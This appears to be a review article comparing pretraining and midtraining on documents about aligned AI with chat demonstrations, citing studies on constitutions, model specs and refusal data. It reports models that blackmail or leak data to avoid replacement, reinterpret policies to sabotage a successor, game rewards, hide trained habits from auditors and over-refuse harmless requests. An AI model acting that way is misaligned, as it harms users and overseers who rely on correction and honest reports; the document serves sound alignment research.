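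Evidence from a different kind of text supports starting earlier in training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, object that documents about aligned AIs never demonstrate the assistant's own behavior during pretraining. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a constitution, into about 10% of their pretraining documents, and trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens. On two-option dilemmas about AI risk, the misalignment rate was 19 percentage points lower when the reflections were included from the start than when they were added only in midtraining. Adding them only in midtraining brought no improvement over ordinary pretraining. In smaller models with less training, the gap between early and midtraining-only reflections was about 4 points.

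Minder and colleagues found that midtraining alone was at least as good as starting early against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. The best time to add text may therefore depend on whether a developer cares more about the model's own choices or about its response to harmful users. However, the reflections are closer to demonstrations than to descriptions, so they don't directly contradict Tice and colleagues' midtraining result.

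The good examples lowered average accuracy on seven standard capability tests from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout, and to 47% when they were introduced at either of the two later points. The researchers call this drop minimal, but accuracy fell further on some tests. With documents throughout, it fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning, while instruction following stayed at 62%. They trained only one model per condition, so some of the variation may be due to chance. None of the seven tests measures over-refusal.

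### How much the scenario test can support

The models in this study only had to choose a lettered answer to each question. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under ordinary instructions and 99% of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, so a capable model can easily recognize which answer is which. A low misalignment score shows that a model tends to select the good answer, but not that it would act well over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak to attempt such tasks.

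Another concern is how similar the documents and questions are. The textbook questions rule out the simplest explanation, that the model had memorized what an AI does in each scenario. But the same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both concern deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight, so the textbook questions test whether the lesson extends to new scenarios of a familiar kind. On a separate personality test, the good examples made little difference to broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on darker traits such as Machiavellianism. The researchers suggest that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect.

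The test concerns loss of control (AIs that escape or undermine human oversight), so it also does not measure refusal of harmful requests. The safety data in post-training mostly targeted misuse, and Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the slight rise, from 9% to 13%, in the misalignment rate of their best model after post-training without a system prompt.

The mismatch also makes the documents look better. The ordinary model scored 34% after safety training aimed at a different problem, and post-training aimed at loss of control might have lowered that score considerably. The Allen Institute for AI trained two other open models of similar size without this intervention. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, OLMo 2 scored 8% and OLMo 3 scored 13%, close to the 9% of the best model in the study. Their training differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but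 it shows that a developer can reach similar scores without adding documents about good AIs.

The most common objection to this approach is that post-training matters far more than anything a model reads beforehand. AI Futures Project makes this objection in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a response to critics who feared that publishing its AI 2027 scenario, a story of AI takeover, would help bring one about. The group points out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator and seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write internet text don't. In the reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues, even simple post-training removed most of the documents' effect. AI Futures Project expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning.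 It adds that if the self-fulfilling prophecy hypothesis were true, it would be good news, because developers could add a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people.

The difference Tice and colleagues found after post-training is a partial answer to the objection, but their post-training included no reinforcement learning. When OpenAI tested the same documents with post-training for reasoning, the effects tended to disappear. The objection is also strongest in ordinary chats, where safety training is thorough. Kutasov and colleagues make their claim about situations that safety training misses, so Claude's helpfulness in everyday use isn't evidence against it.

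### Anthropic's stories and constitutional documents

To test that claim, Kutasov and colleagues applied SDF to a Claude base model, which is much more capable than the models above. The comparison model had only the light chat training. Neither their staged scenarios nor the two-option questions measure refusal of harmful user requests.

Their first experiment used only 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories. The researchers gave a base model the full text of Claude's constitution, followed by a note that Claude had written stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution, and the model continued with a story. The prompt didn't mention blackmail or any other test scenario, so the stories were much further from the test than Tice and colleagues' documents were. They still reduced the misalignment rate significantly.

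The researchers then added documents about the constitution. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into thousands of subtypes (one was a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress). It drafted documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. Some were neutral or critical, because the researchers wanted a realistic range of opinion. Any quotation from Claude had to follow the constitution, so the set probably contained some demonstrations too. The researchers found that documents taught the constitution better than the same material in chat form.

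A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew. A large set of constitutional documents with an emphasis on positive stories gave the best result, lowering the rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large effect for text unrelated to the test, but the model still resorted to blackmail in almost one case in five. Both results come from lightly tuned models before reinforcement learning, not from a released version of Claude. Blackmail is also only one kind of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in other scenarios.

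For the later mixtures, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows good "mental health", reasoning that a model's idea of a character draws heavily on human psychology. The AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its experience of doing so. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging exchanges with users. Adding the stories to the constitutional documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

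The researchers don't know which features of the stories were responsible. They believe the psychological theme is important but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They didn't report a comparison with equally long stories that lack the theme, or with stories that show the same actions without the inner monologue.

Tice and colleagues had much less success with two midtraining mixtures of fiction than with documents written around the test scenarios. One mixture contained public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other contained stories about a virtuous character with an invented name, based on a list of constitutional principles. The researchers suggest that most of the tokens in long stories go to plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model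 may be too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. The other documents may also have done better mainly because they resembled the test, but that can't explain Anthropic's results, since its stories didn't resemble the test either. Training models of several sizes on the same stories would show whether the difference comes from the size of the model or the way the stories were written.

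## The case for documents first and demonstrations second

A developer can use both documents and demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that principles and demonstrations together seem to work best, and Anthropic trains Claude on both. The argument for putting documents first is that a set of refusals usually fits more than one rule, so a model can learn the wrong rule even from good examples. Documents that come first can explain the right rule, and the demonstrations then train the model to act on it.

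### Refusals that fit two rules

Suppose a model trains on a hundred dialogues in which users ask for help forging a prescription, buying sleeping pills illegally or slipping pills into someone's drink, and the assistant declines every time. These refusals fit the rule "avoid helping people cause harm", but they fit "avoid talking about medication" just as well. The two rules lead to different behavior only on later requests. A model that learned the rule about medication refuses to say how long to wait after a sleeping pill before driving, which is over-refusal, but writes a fake reference from a former landlord when asked.

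Write $D$ for the demonstrations and $h$ for a rule. If training worked like Bayesian updating, which is an idealization, the relative weight of the two rules after training would be

$$\frac{p(h_{\text{harm}} \mid D)}{p(h_{\text{topic}} \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid h_{\text{harm}})}{p(D \mid h_{\text{topic}})} \cdot \frac{p(h_{\text{harm}})}{p(h_{\text{topic}})}$$

When both rules predict the refusals equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and a thousand more such refusals would leave it at 1. To change it, the developer can add demonstrations for which the rules make different predictions, such as a helpful answer to the question about driving. Or the developer can change the second factor before the demonstrations begin, by training on documents that explain why an assistant refuses.

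The argument predates midtraining. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) described systems that competently pursue a goal that fit their training but that their designers didn't intend. In one test, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model first replied "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question before answering.

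They also suggested a possible case in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If it had trained mostly on innocuous questions, "give an informative answer" would have fit the data as well as the intended rule did. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the training may simply have rewarded the harmful answer.

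Developers still run into this problem. A team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples of it doing this. Each example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found similar behavior in real refusals. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Llama 3.1-8B trained this way declined to explain how to blow up a house, and also how to blow up a balloon. In another experiment, they included an explicit refusal only when the harmful request contained a particular word. For other harmful requests, the responses only explained the harm. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down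 from 88%. Across the five words tested, the average drop was about 14 percentage points.

The words are only a partial explanation, since the model also answered fewer harmless "money" questions when the refusal statements accompanied other words. Still, the model had learned something closer to "avoid this word" than to "avoid helping people cause harm", even though most of its training examples were helpful answers. Teaching the second rule probably requires helpful answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which RefuseWeb lacks. The absurd refusals that Li and colleagues found in SafeLM may have a similar cause, although their comparison can't establish it.

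Including reasons in the demonstrations can also reduce the ambiguity. On one set of harmless questions that sound harmful, Kim and Kim's model answered 39% after training on refusal statements with explanations, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. It answered 80% when each explanation named the specific action and its danger. All three versions complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. Documents therefore need to be compared with these better demonstrations as well as with bare refusals.

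### Identical cheese preferences, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine what later demonstrations teach. They start with a model spec, a document like Claude's constitution. They train a model on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tune it on chats in which an assistant follows the spec.

In their simplest experiment, the chats contained preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things or American things, or might just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-America values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

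After training, the first model preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese chats, generalized less well to the intended values than models trained on both the documents and the chats.

The result supports documents followed by demonstrations, but there is a simpler explanation for part of it. Documents about pro-America values might make a model more pro-America whatever comes next. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models to separate these possibilities. Let $T$ be how strongly a model expresses a value, with $M$ for the documents and $F$ for the cheese chats. If the documents change what the chats teach, then

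$$T(M, F) - T(F) - T(M) + T(\varnothing) > 0$$

Documents and demonstrations together should add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Baines and colleagues calculated this extra effect for both values in all six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for pro-America values but not for affordability. An exact match with the original results was unlikely, because the team had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code and trained each model only once. Even so, the effect seems much less dependable than results from the original pair of models suggest.

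Their own experiment gave a clearer result with ambiguous demonstrations. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one rule or the other. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each version on 8,192 assignments for which both rules pick the same crew. When the rules later disagreed, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on cheapest-crew documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

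The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with examples that favored the other rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Bayesian updating would predict a large change, because only these examples distinguish between the rules. Even if each one favored the other rule by odds of only 1.1 to 1, together they would shift the odds between the rules by a factor of about six million.

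Refusal datasets can accidentally include refusals written from harmless pages, since the classifiers behind RefuseWeb may have flagged some of these pages too. If a model is trained on a refusal written from a harmless page about medication, that example is evidence that the rule is "avoid this topic" rather than "avoid helping people cause harm". A few of these mistakes might outweigh many documents that explain the right rule.

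### The test with a company email agent

For a more realistic test, Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a chat with one question and one answer.

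In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. No user makes a harmful request, so this test doesn't measure refusals.

The models here had also already been instruction-tuned. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the method normally starts from a base model, but the team used instruction-tuned models in these tests to see whether the method would help production models. Another commenter had argued that the order matters, because a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of how it should pretend to behave, whereas a base model has no identity to protect. The agentic results don't test that argument, since the models were already assistants when they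 were trained on the documents.

The table gives the original misalignment rates, with Baines and colleagues' remeasurements of the released models in parentheses.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (67.4%) | 54% (50.9%) |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% (47.9%) | 14% (14.0%) |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% (3.3%) | 7% (10.7%) |

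Li, Wichers and colleagues say that neither documents nor demonstrations alone come close to the combination. This is clearly true of demonstrations on Qwen2.5, where adding documents removed most of the remaining misalignment. But on Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning had already reduced the misalignment rate to 14%, and in the remeasurement, adding documents lowered it by only about 3 more points.

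Documents could also replace written reasoning in the demonstrations. Both models did better when trained on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning than when trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. The researchers see this as a way to teach good reasoning without training directly on a model's reasoning text. Such training might make the text less reliable for monitoring the model.

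Another experiment varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. At a 40-fold reduction, 2,000 demonstrations with documents would match 80,000 without them, though this doesn't count the resources needed to generate the documents and train on them.

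The advantage disappeared on Qwen3 when demonstrations with reasoning were plentiful. Both approaches then had misalignment rates near zero, so the test was too easy to show whether documents still helped. The researchers acknowledge that the method might not keep its advantage when developers use a lot of computing power to train models to reason. Each point on these curves also comes from a single training run.

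The agentic result resisted contrary demonstrations better than the choice of crews did, but only up to a point. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good replies with ones that violated the spec. With 2% bad replies, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had trained on the documents, and reached 65% if it hadn't. With 20% bad replies, the documents no longer kept the rate below the original model's. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the replies were bad.

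Baines and colleagues' curve is a better guide to how much protection the documents provide than the flatter curve in Li, Wichers and colleagues' own chart of this test. The Qwen2.5 model in that chart started at about 50% with no bad replies, even though the paper's main result for the same training was 5%. Because the model started near its original rate, it had little room to get worse.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

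A developer who uses this method has to decide what the documents should say. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they require. The second added the values and reasons behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many narrower subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

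Both longer specs lowered the misalignment rate in the email-agent tests. They also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent might decide that a rule about protecting the company requires it to sabotage its replacement.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
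| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons did more than subrules to prevent this failure. They make it harder to claim that a rule permits the harm it exists to prevent. The same might apply to refusals. A model that has learned only the rule "don't help forge prescriptions" might accept a user's claim that a copy of an expired prescription isn't a forgery, while one that has learned why a doctor must approve each prescription has a reason to decline. The experiment didn't include users who argue with the rules, so this remains a prediction.

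Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini 3 Flash also provides some evidence for explanations, though it is weaker. Early documents based on a short list of traits tended to include those traits in situations where they didn't belong. The spec that worked best also explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them, but the team didn't test the effect of these explanations separately.

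### What carries over to refusals

The Google DeepMind team found that demonstrations improved results on all four of its safety tests. The tests covered therapy conversations with a deluded client, pressure to break constraints, threats to the model's autonomy, and an adversary trying to draw out violations of particular traits. Adding documents before the demonstrations improved results further on most of the tests. But the team also spent many weeks without positive results from documents and often saw severe losses of capability. It suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because the model hadn't yet learned chat skills that the documents could erase. This is a practical reason to put documents first. The Bayesian argument doesn't provide one, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in either order.

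O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to harmful requests in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents that said AIs may misbehave in a special context, marked by an invented token, but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions of this kind, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. On six broader tests, one of which used forbidden requests, the average rates were 17% and 41%.

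The documents therefore changed what harmful demonstrations taught the model, although many of the documents contained example transcripts and so weren't pure descriptions. The results didn't hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, explicitly instructing the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, limited the risky advice better and did about as well on the broader tests.

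All of these demonstrations came in fine-tuning, after the documents. If a developer mixes documents and refusal dialogues throughout pretraining, the model has no separate stage for learning the rule before practicing it. The method would be easier to apply if the developer put documents about refusals in midtraining and then used the refusals that ordinary safety tuning already includes. Tice and colleagues used a similar sequence, but their documents didn't match their safety tuning, so the documents didn't explain the refusals that followed.

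Documents also can't replace a broad set of demonstrated refusals. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven clauses of their charter but demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses without demonstrations 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

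Documents may also fail to change the behavior of small models. In the same experiments, they had no effect on the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount tested. The models that Maini and colleagues pretrained on refusal dialogues had only 1.7 billion parameters, so adding documents to their training might have made no difference.

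## When a described behavior becomes the model's own

A model can learn a description well enough to recite it and still not act on it. Since 2023, researchers have been studying what makes the difference. The earliest experiments used models that are now very old, so their low success rates are not a guide to current models. The experiments are still useful because they changed one condition at a time.

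### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots with one habit each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of these habits but no examples of them. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, with 100 questions per chatbot, and checked whether the reply showed that chatbot's habit.

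At first, the training data contained 300 identical copies of each description. The model succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed that difference to noisy scoring on one task. The model did worse after five passes through the data than after one.

The researchers then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%, although the paraphrases also contained no examples of the habits. In a related test, the model beat the untrained baseline even when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases and the rest were copies.

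The researchers also added three more chatbots, this time with both descriptions and sample dialogues. They hoped the model would learn from these that descriptions predict behavior, and would apply this to the other seven. The dialogues improved accuracy when the descriptions were paraphrased, but made no difference when the descriptions were identical copies.

Accuracy also rose with model size for both GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1, partly because small models are worse at these tasks even with the description in the prompt. With enough data, even the smallest models learned to recall each chatbot's behavior about as well as the largest, but they improved much less at behaving that way themselves. Quizzing a small model on its safety policy is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the policy.

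In these tests, the prompt named the chatbot. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best average score on this version was 9%, although GPT-3 answered in German most of the time with one prompt.

Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Descriptions of refusals require a similar connection between the AI systems in the text and the assistant whose turn the model is writing.

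### Why a statement can change a reply

Suppose training takes one small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to make a description $d$ more probable. The log-probability of a refusal $r$ in response to a request $q$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid q) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid q)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, parameter changes that make the description more probable also make the refusal more probable. This suggests why paraphrases might help. A model can predict identical copies by memorizing one string of words, but 300 paraphrases have little in common except their meaning, so an update that helps predict all of them may be more likely to affect behavior too. This is only a guess, and Berglund and colleagues left the question open.

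Earlier training can bring the gradients closer together. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias was, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

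Next, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. The model used the new statements more when they carried the tag that had proved reliable. It had learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, so better memorization didn't explain the difference. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed what the model learned from later text.

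Gradients for statements with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with gradients for the matching questions and answers. The effect was small and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement, and it practically vanished when each update used nearly the whole dataset. Contrary to this pattern, when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, statements with a tag the model had never seen before worked better than those with the reliable tag.

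Berglund and colleagues found something similar with two invented news sources that disagreed about what various chatbots do. When TechNews was right about 75% of the chatbots for which the model had other evidence, the model gave TechNews's version for the remaining chatbots 92% of the time. But the model only had to recall the descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

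If the same thing happens in pretraining, documents about AI systems that refuse should have more effect when the data also contains dialogues in which AI systems do refuse. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, provide stronger evidence that descriptions need this kind of support. They trained models on the code of randomly generated Python functions, then asked for a function's output without showing the code. For code $s$, a function name or other pointer $c$, an input $x$ and an output $y$, the two relevant losses are

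$$L_{\text{describe}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c), \qquad L_{\text{execute}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Lowering the first doesn't require lowering the second, and models trained only on the code of new functions did poorly. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on both code and worked examples for 100 other functions before training it on the code of the new ones. This model gave the right output for the new functions 37% of the time. After the first stage of training, which this comparison doesn't count, a function's code was as useful as up to 100 worked examples. The model was still less reliable than when the code was in its prompt.

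This order differs from the one Anthropic's researchers favor, in which documents come before demonstrations. Cook and colleagues also tried training on all the descriptions first and then on worked examples for some of them. That also helped with the descriptions without examples, especially when the second stage used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In a separate test with invented grammars, however, starting with the descriptions was less accurate than teaching the connection first. For refusals, this suggests first showing a model some policies alongside dialogues that follow them, then adding documents about policies it has no dialogues for.

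Descriptions also compensated for demonstrations that lacked variety. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on new ciphers. Their examples mostly shifted letters by a few common amounts, and the model did worse with other amounts. Adding the cipher's code to the examples gave better results than either alone. A refusal dataset that covers some harms much more thoroughly than others has a similar gap. But code specifies an output exactly, whereas "decline harmful requests" requires judgment. The models also learned less from plain-English versions of the functions than from code.

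### Statements against demonstrated refusals

Meinke and Evans tested the two kinds of text against each other on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on demonstrations of an assistant refusing to give advice about ailing body parts but giving it about broken objects. In each run, they left four of the 16 body parts and four of the 16 objects out of the demonstrations.

The left-out items appeared only in statements, which came in 200 phrasings. For two of the four body parts, the statements said questions should be answered, which conflicted with the pattern in the demonstrations. For the other two, they said questions should be refused. The objects were split the same way. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different items.

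To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. Let $D$ be a model trained only on demonstrations, and $M$ one trained on demonstrations and statements. For a question about item $x$, the effect is

$$s_x \left( \log \frac{p_M(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_M(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{Sure} \mid x)}{p_D(\text{Sorry} \mid x)} \right)$$

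where $s_x$ is $+1$ if the statements say to answer and $-1$ if they say to refuse. A positive value means that the statements moved the model in the direction they described.

The average effect was 0.58 nats (units of the natural logarithm), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. This multiplies the odds by $e^{0.58}$, or about 1.79. The model trained only on demonstrations had a median probability of 1% of starting with "Sure" when asked about a body part. Multiplying those odds by 1.79 gives

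$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1.79 \approx 0.0181, \qquad p \approx \frac{0.0181}{1.0181} \approx 1.8\%$$

Meinke and Evans give the new probability as 3%, but that would require a shift of about 1.1 nats, which is outside their confidence interval. The top of the interval corresponds to 2.5%. The statements had a detectable effect, but the model would still have refused about 98 times out of 100.

The same shift of 0.58 nats would have mattered more if the demonstrations had left the model undecided, raising the probability from 50% to 64%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that demonstrations outweigh statements when the two conflict, but weaker evidence about the effect of statements when demonstrations are absent or ambiguous. A developer who wants refusals would also normally write documents that agree with the demonstrations.

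If implicit meta-learning were at work, the statements should have had more effect once the model had evidence that such statements were true. Meinke and Evans added 200 statements that correctly described the demonstrations, but the effect was 0.42 nats, no larger than before. In a second task, the extra statements helped a little.

The second task also allowed a comparison of model sizes. Models learned to write profiles of teachers, with mostly men from European countries and mostly women from African ones, or the reverse. Statements about countries left out of the demonstrations sometimes contradicted this pattern. The average effect grew only modestly with size in GPT-3, from 0.31 nats in the smallest model, with 0.4 billion parameters, to 0.52 in the largest, which has 175 billion and is more than 400 times as large. An effect of 0.52 nats would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%.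 The effect was stronger in Llama-2, at 1.46 nats with 7 billion parameters and 0.99 with 13 billion, so size was not the only factor.

The models did more than match words. Statements about a country usually also affected, though less strongly, profiles of teachers from its capital, which the statements hadn't mentioned.

### Larger collections of documents

Later document sets were much larger than a few hundred paraphrases. Hu and colleagues trained models on either 150 million tokens about a fictional Claude that always games its reward when it can, or 92 million tokens about one that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. Because the models had only been pretrained, the researchers included several sample transcripts in the test prompt to show the format, none of which contained reward hacking. The test tasks tempted the model to cheat, for example by exaggerating a phone's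 features in a review meant to persuade, but none of the tasks tested refusal.

| Model | Before the documents | After "always games its reward" | After "never games its reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Descriptions alone therefore changed behavior in both directions, but only by a few percentage points. Two smaller models in the series were exceptions. In one, the documents about cheating didn't increase reward hacking, which the researchers couldn't explain. In the other, the documents about honesty didn't reduce it, possibly because that model often failed to stay on task. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, so the larger size of the cheating dataset probably wasn't the cause.

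The documents also had an unintended effect. The largest model's private reasoning mentioned seeking reward 0.5% of the time before training and 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. After training on the documents about a Claude that never cheats, the figure was 2.2%. Some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and the model seems to have picked up the focus on reward along with the good behavior.

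Supervised fine-tuning weakened these effects more than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning uses replies written elsewhere, while reinforcement learning works with replies the model already tends to give.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used descriptions and demonstrations to give Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 14 bad habits, including flattery and secret political loyalties. For each habit, they trained one set of models on 3,000 chats that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. They trained another set on 40,000 documents about evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the habit. Both methods worked, a much stronger result than GPT-3's 17%. But the system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4, so the model didn't have to infer this.

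The study's results don't show which of the two methods is stronger, because the published measurements were taken after a further stage that trained the models not to admit their habits. This stage included chat demonstrations of the habits, even for models that had started with documents. Models trained on documents did admit their habits more readily than those trained on demonstrations.

Documents can also change a model's behavior without describing any AI behavior. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied only what their documents said about the people who use AI assistants. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each version of the documents, with roughly 12,000 documents per version. In one version, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit others.

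The model trained on documents about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for models trained on the other versions. It had become suspicious of people specifically. In a game where players could send money and hope to get some back, it sent an average of 8 cents out of $10 to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The model's beliefs about users had already begun to change when such documents made up only 1% of the training text.

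This could matter for refusals because nearly every document or dialogue about an AI refusing includes a user who wants something harmful. A large collection of these texts might teach a model that users usually have harmful intentions, and so contribute to over-refusal. Developers could test this by adding documents about the same AI helping ordinary people.

Large document sets don't always produce the intended change. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. They hoped that a model that later learned to reward hack wouldn't conclude that it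 was a bad model in general, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehavior. O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a similar idea in one model, though their training prompts contained an invented token that referred back to the documents.

### From practice to identity

So far, the model has had to turn a description into behavior. A model can also do the reverse and use its own behavior to identify itself as a character it has learned about. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of the German-speaking Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name. It said Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without earlier replies.

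The model failed the same test for the other two chatbots. Seeing its own replies full of words that began with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed the test for all three chatbots.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more vowel-initial words. The model that had already trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions needed all seven. The model trained on the descriptions called itself Axolotl increasingly often for the first two rounds, then less and less often even as it behaved more like Axolotl. Its stated identity therefore can't fully explain the faster learning.

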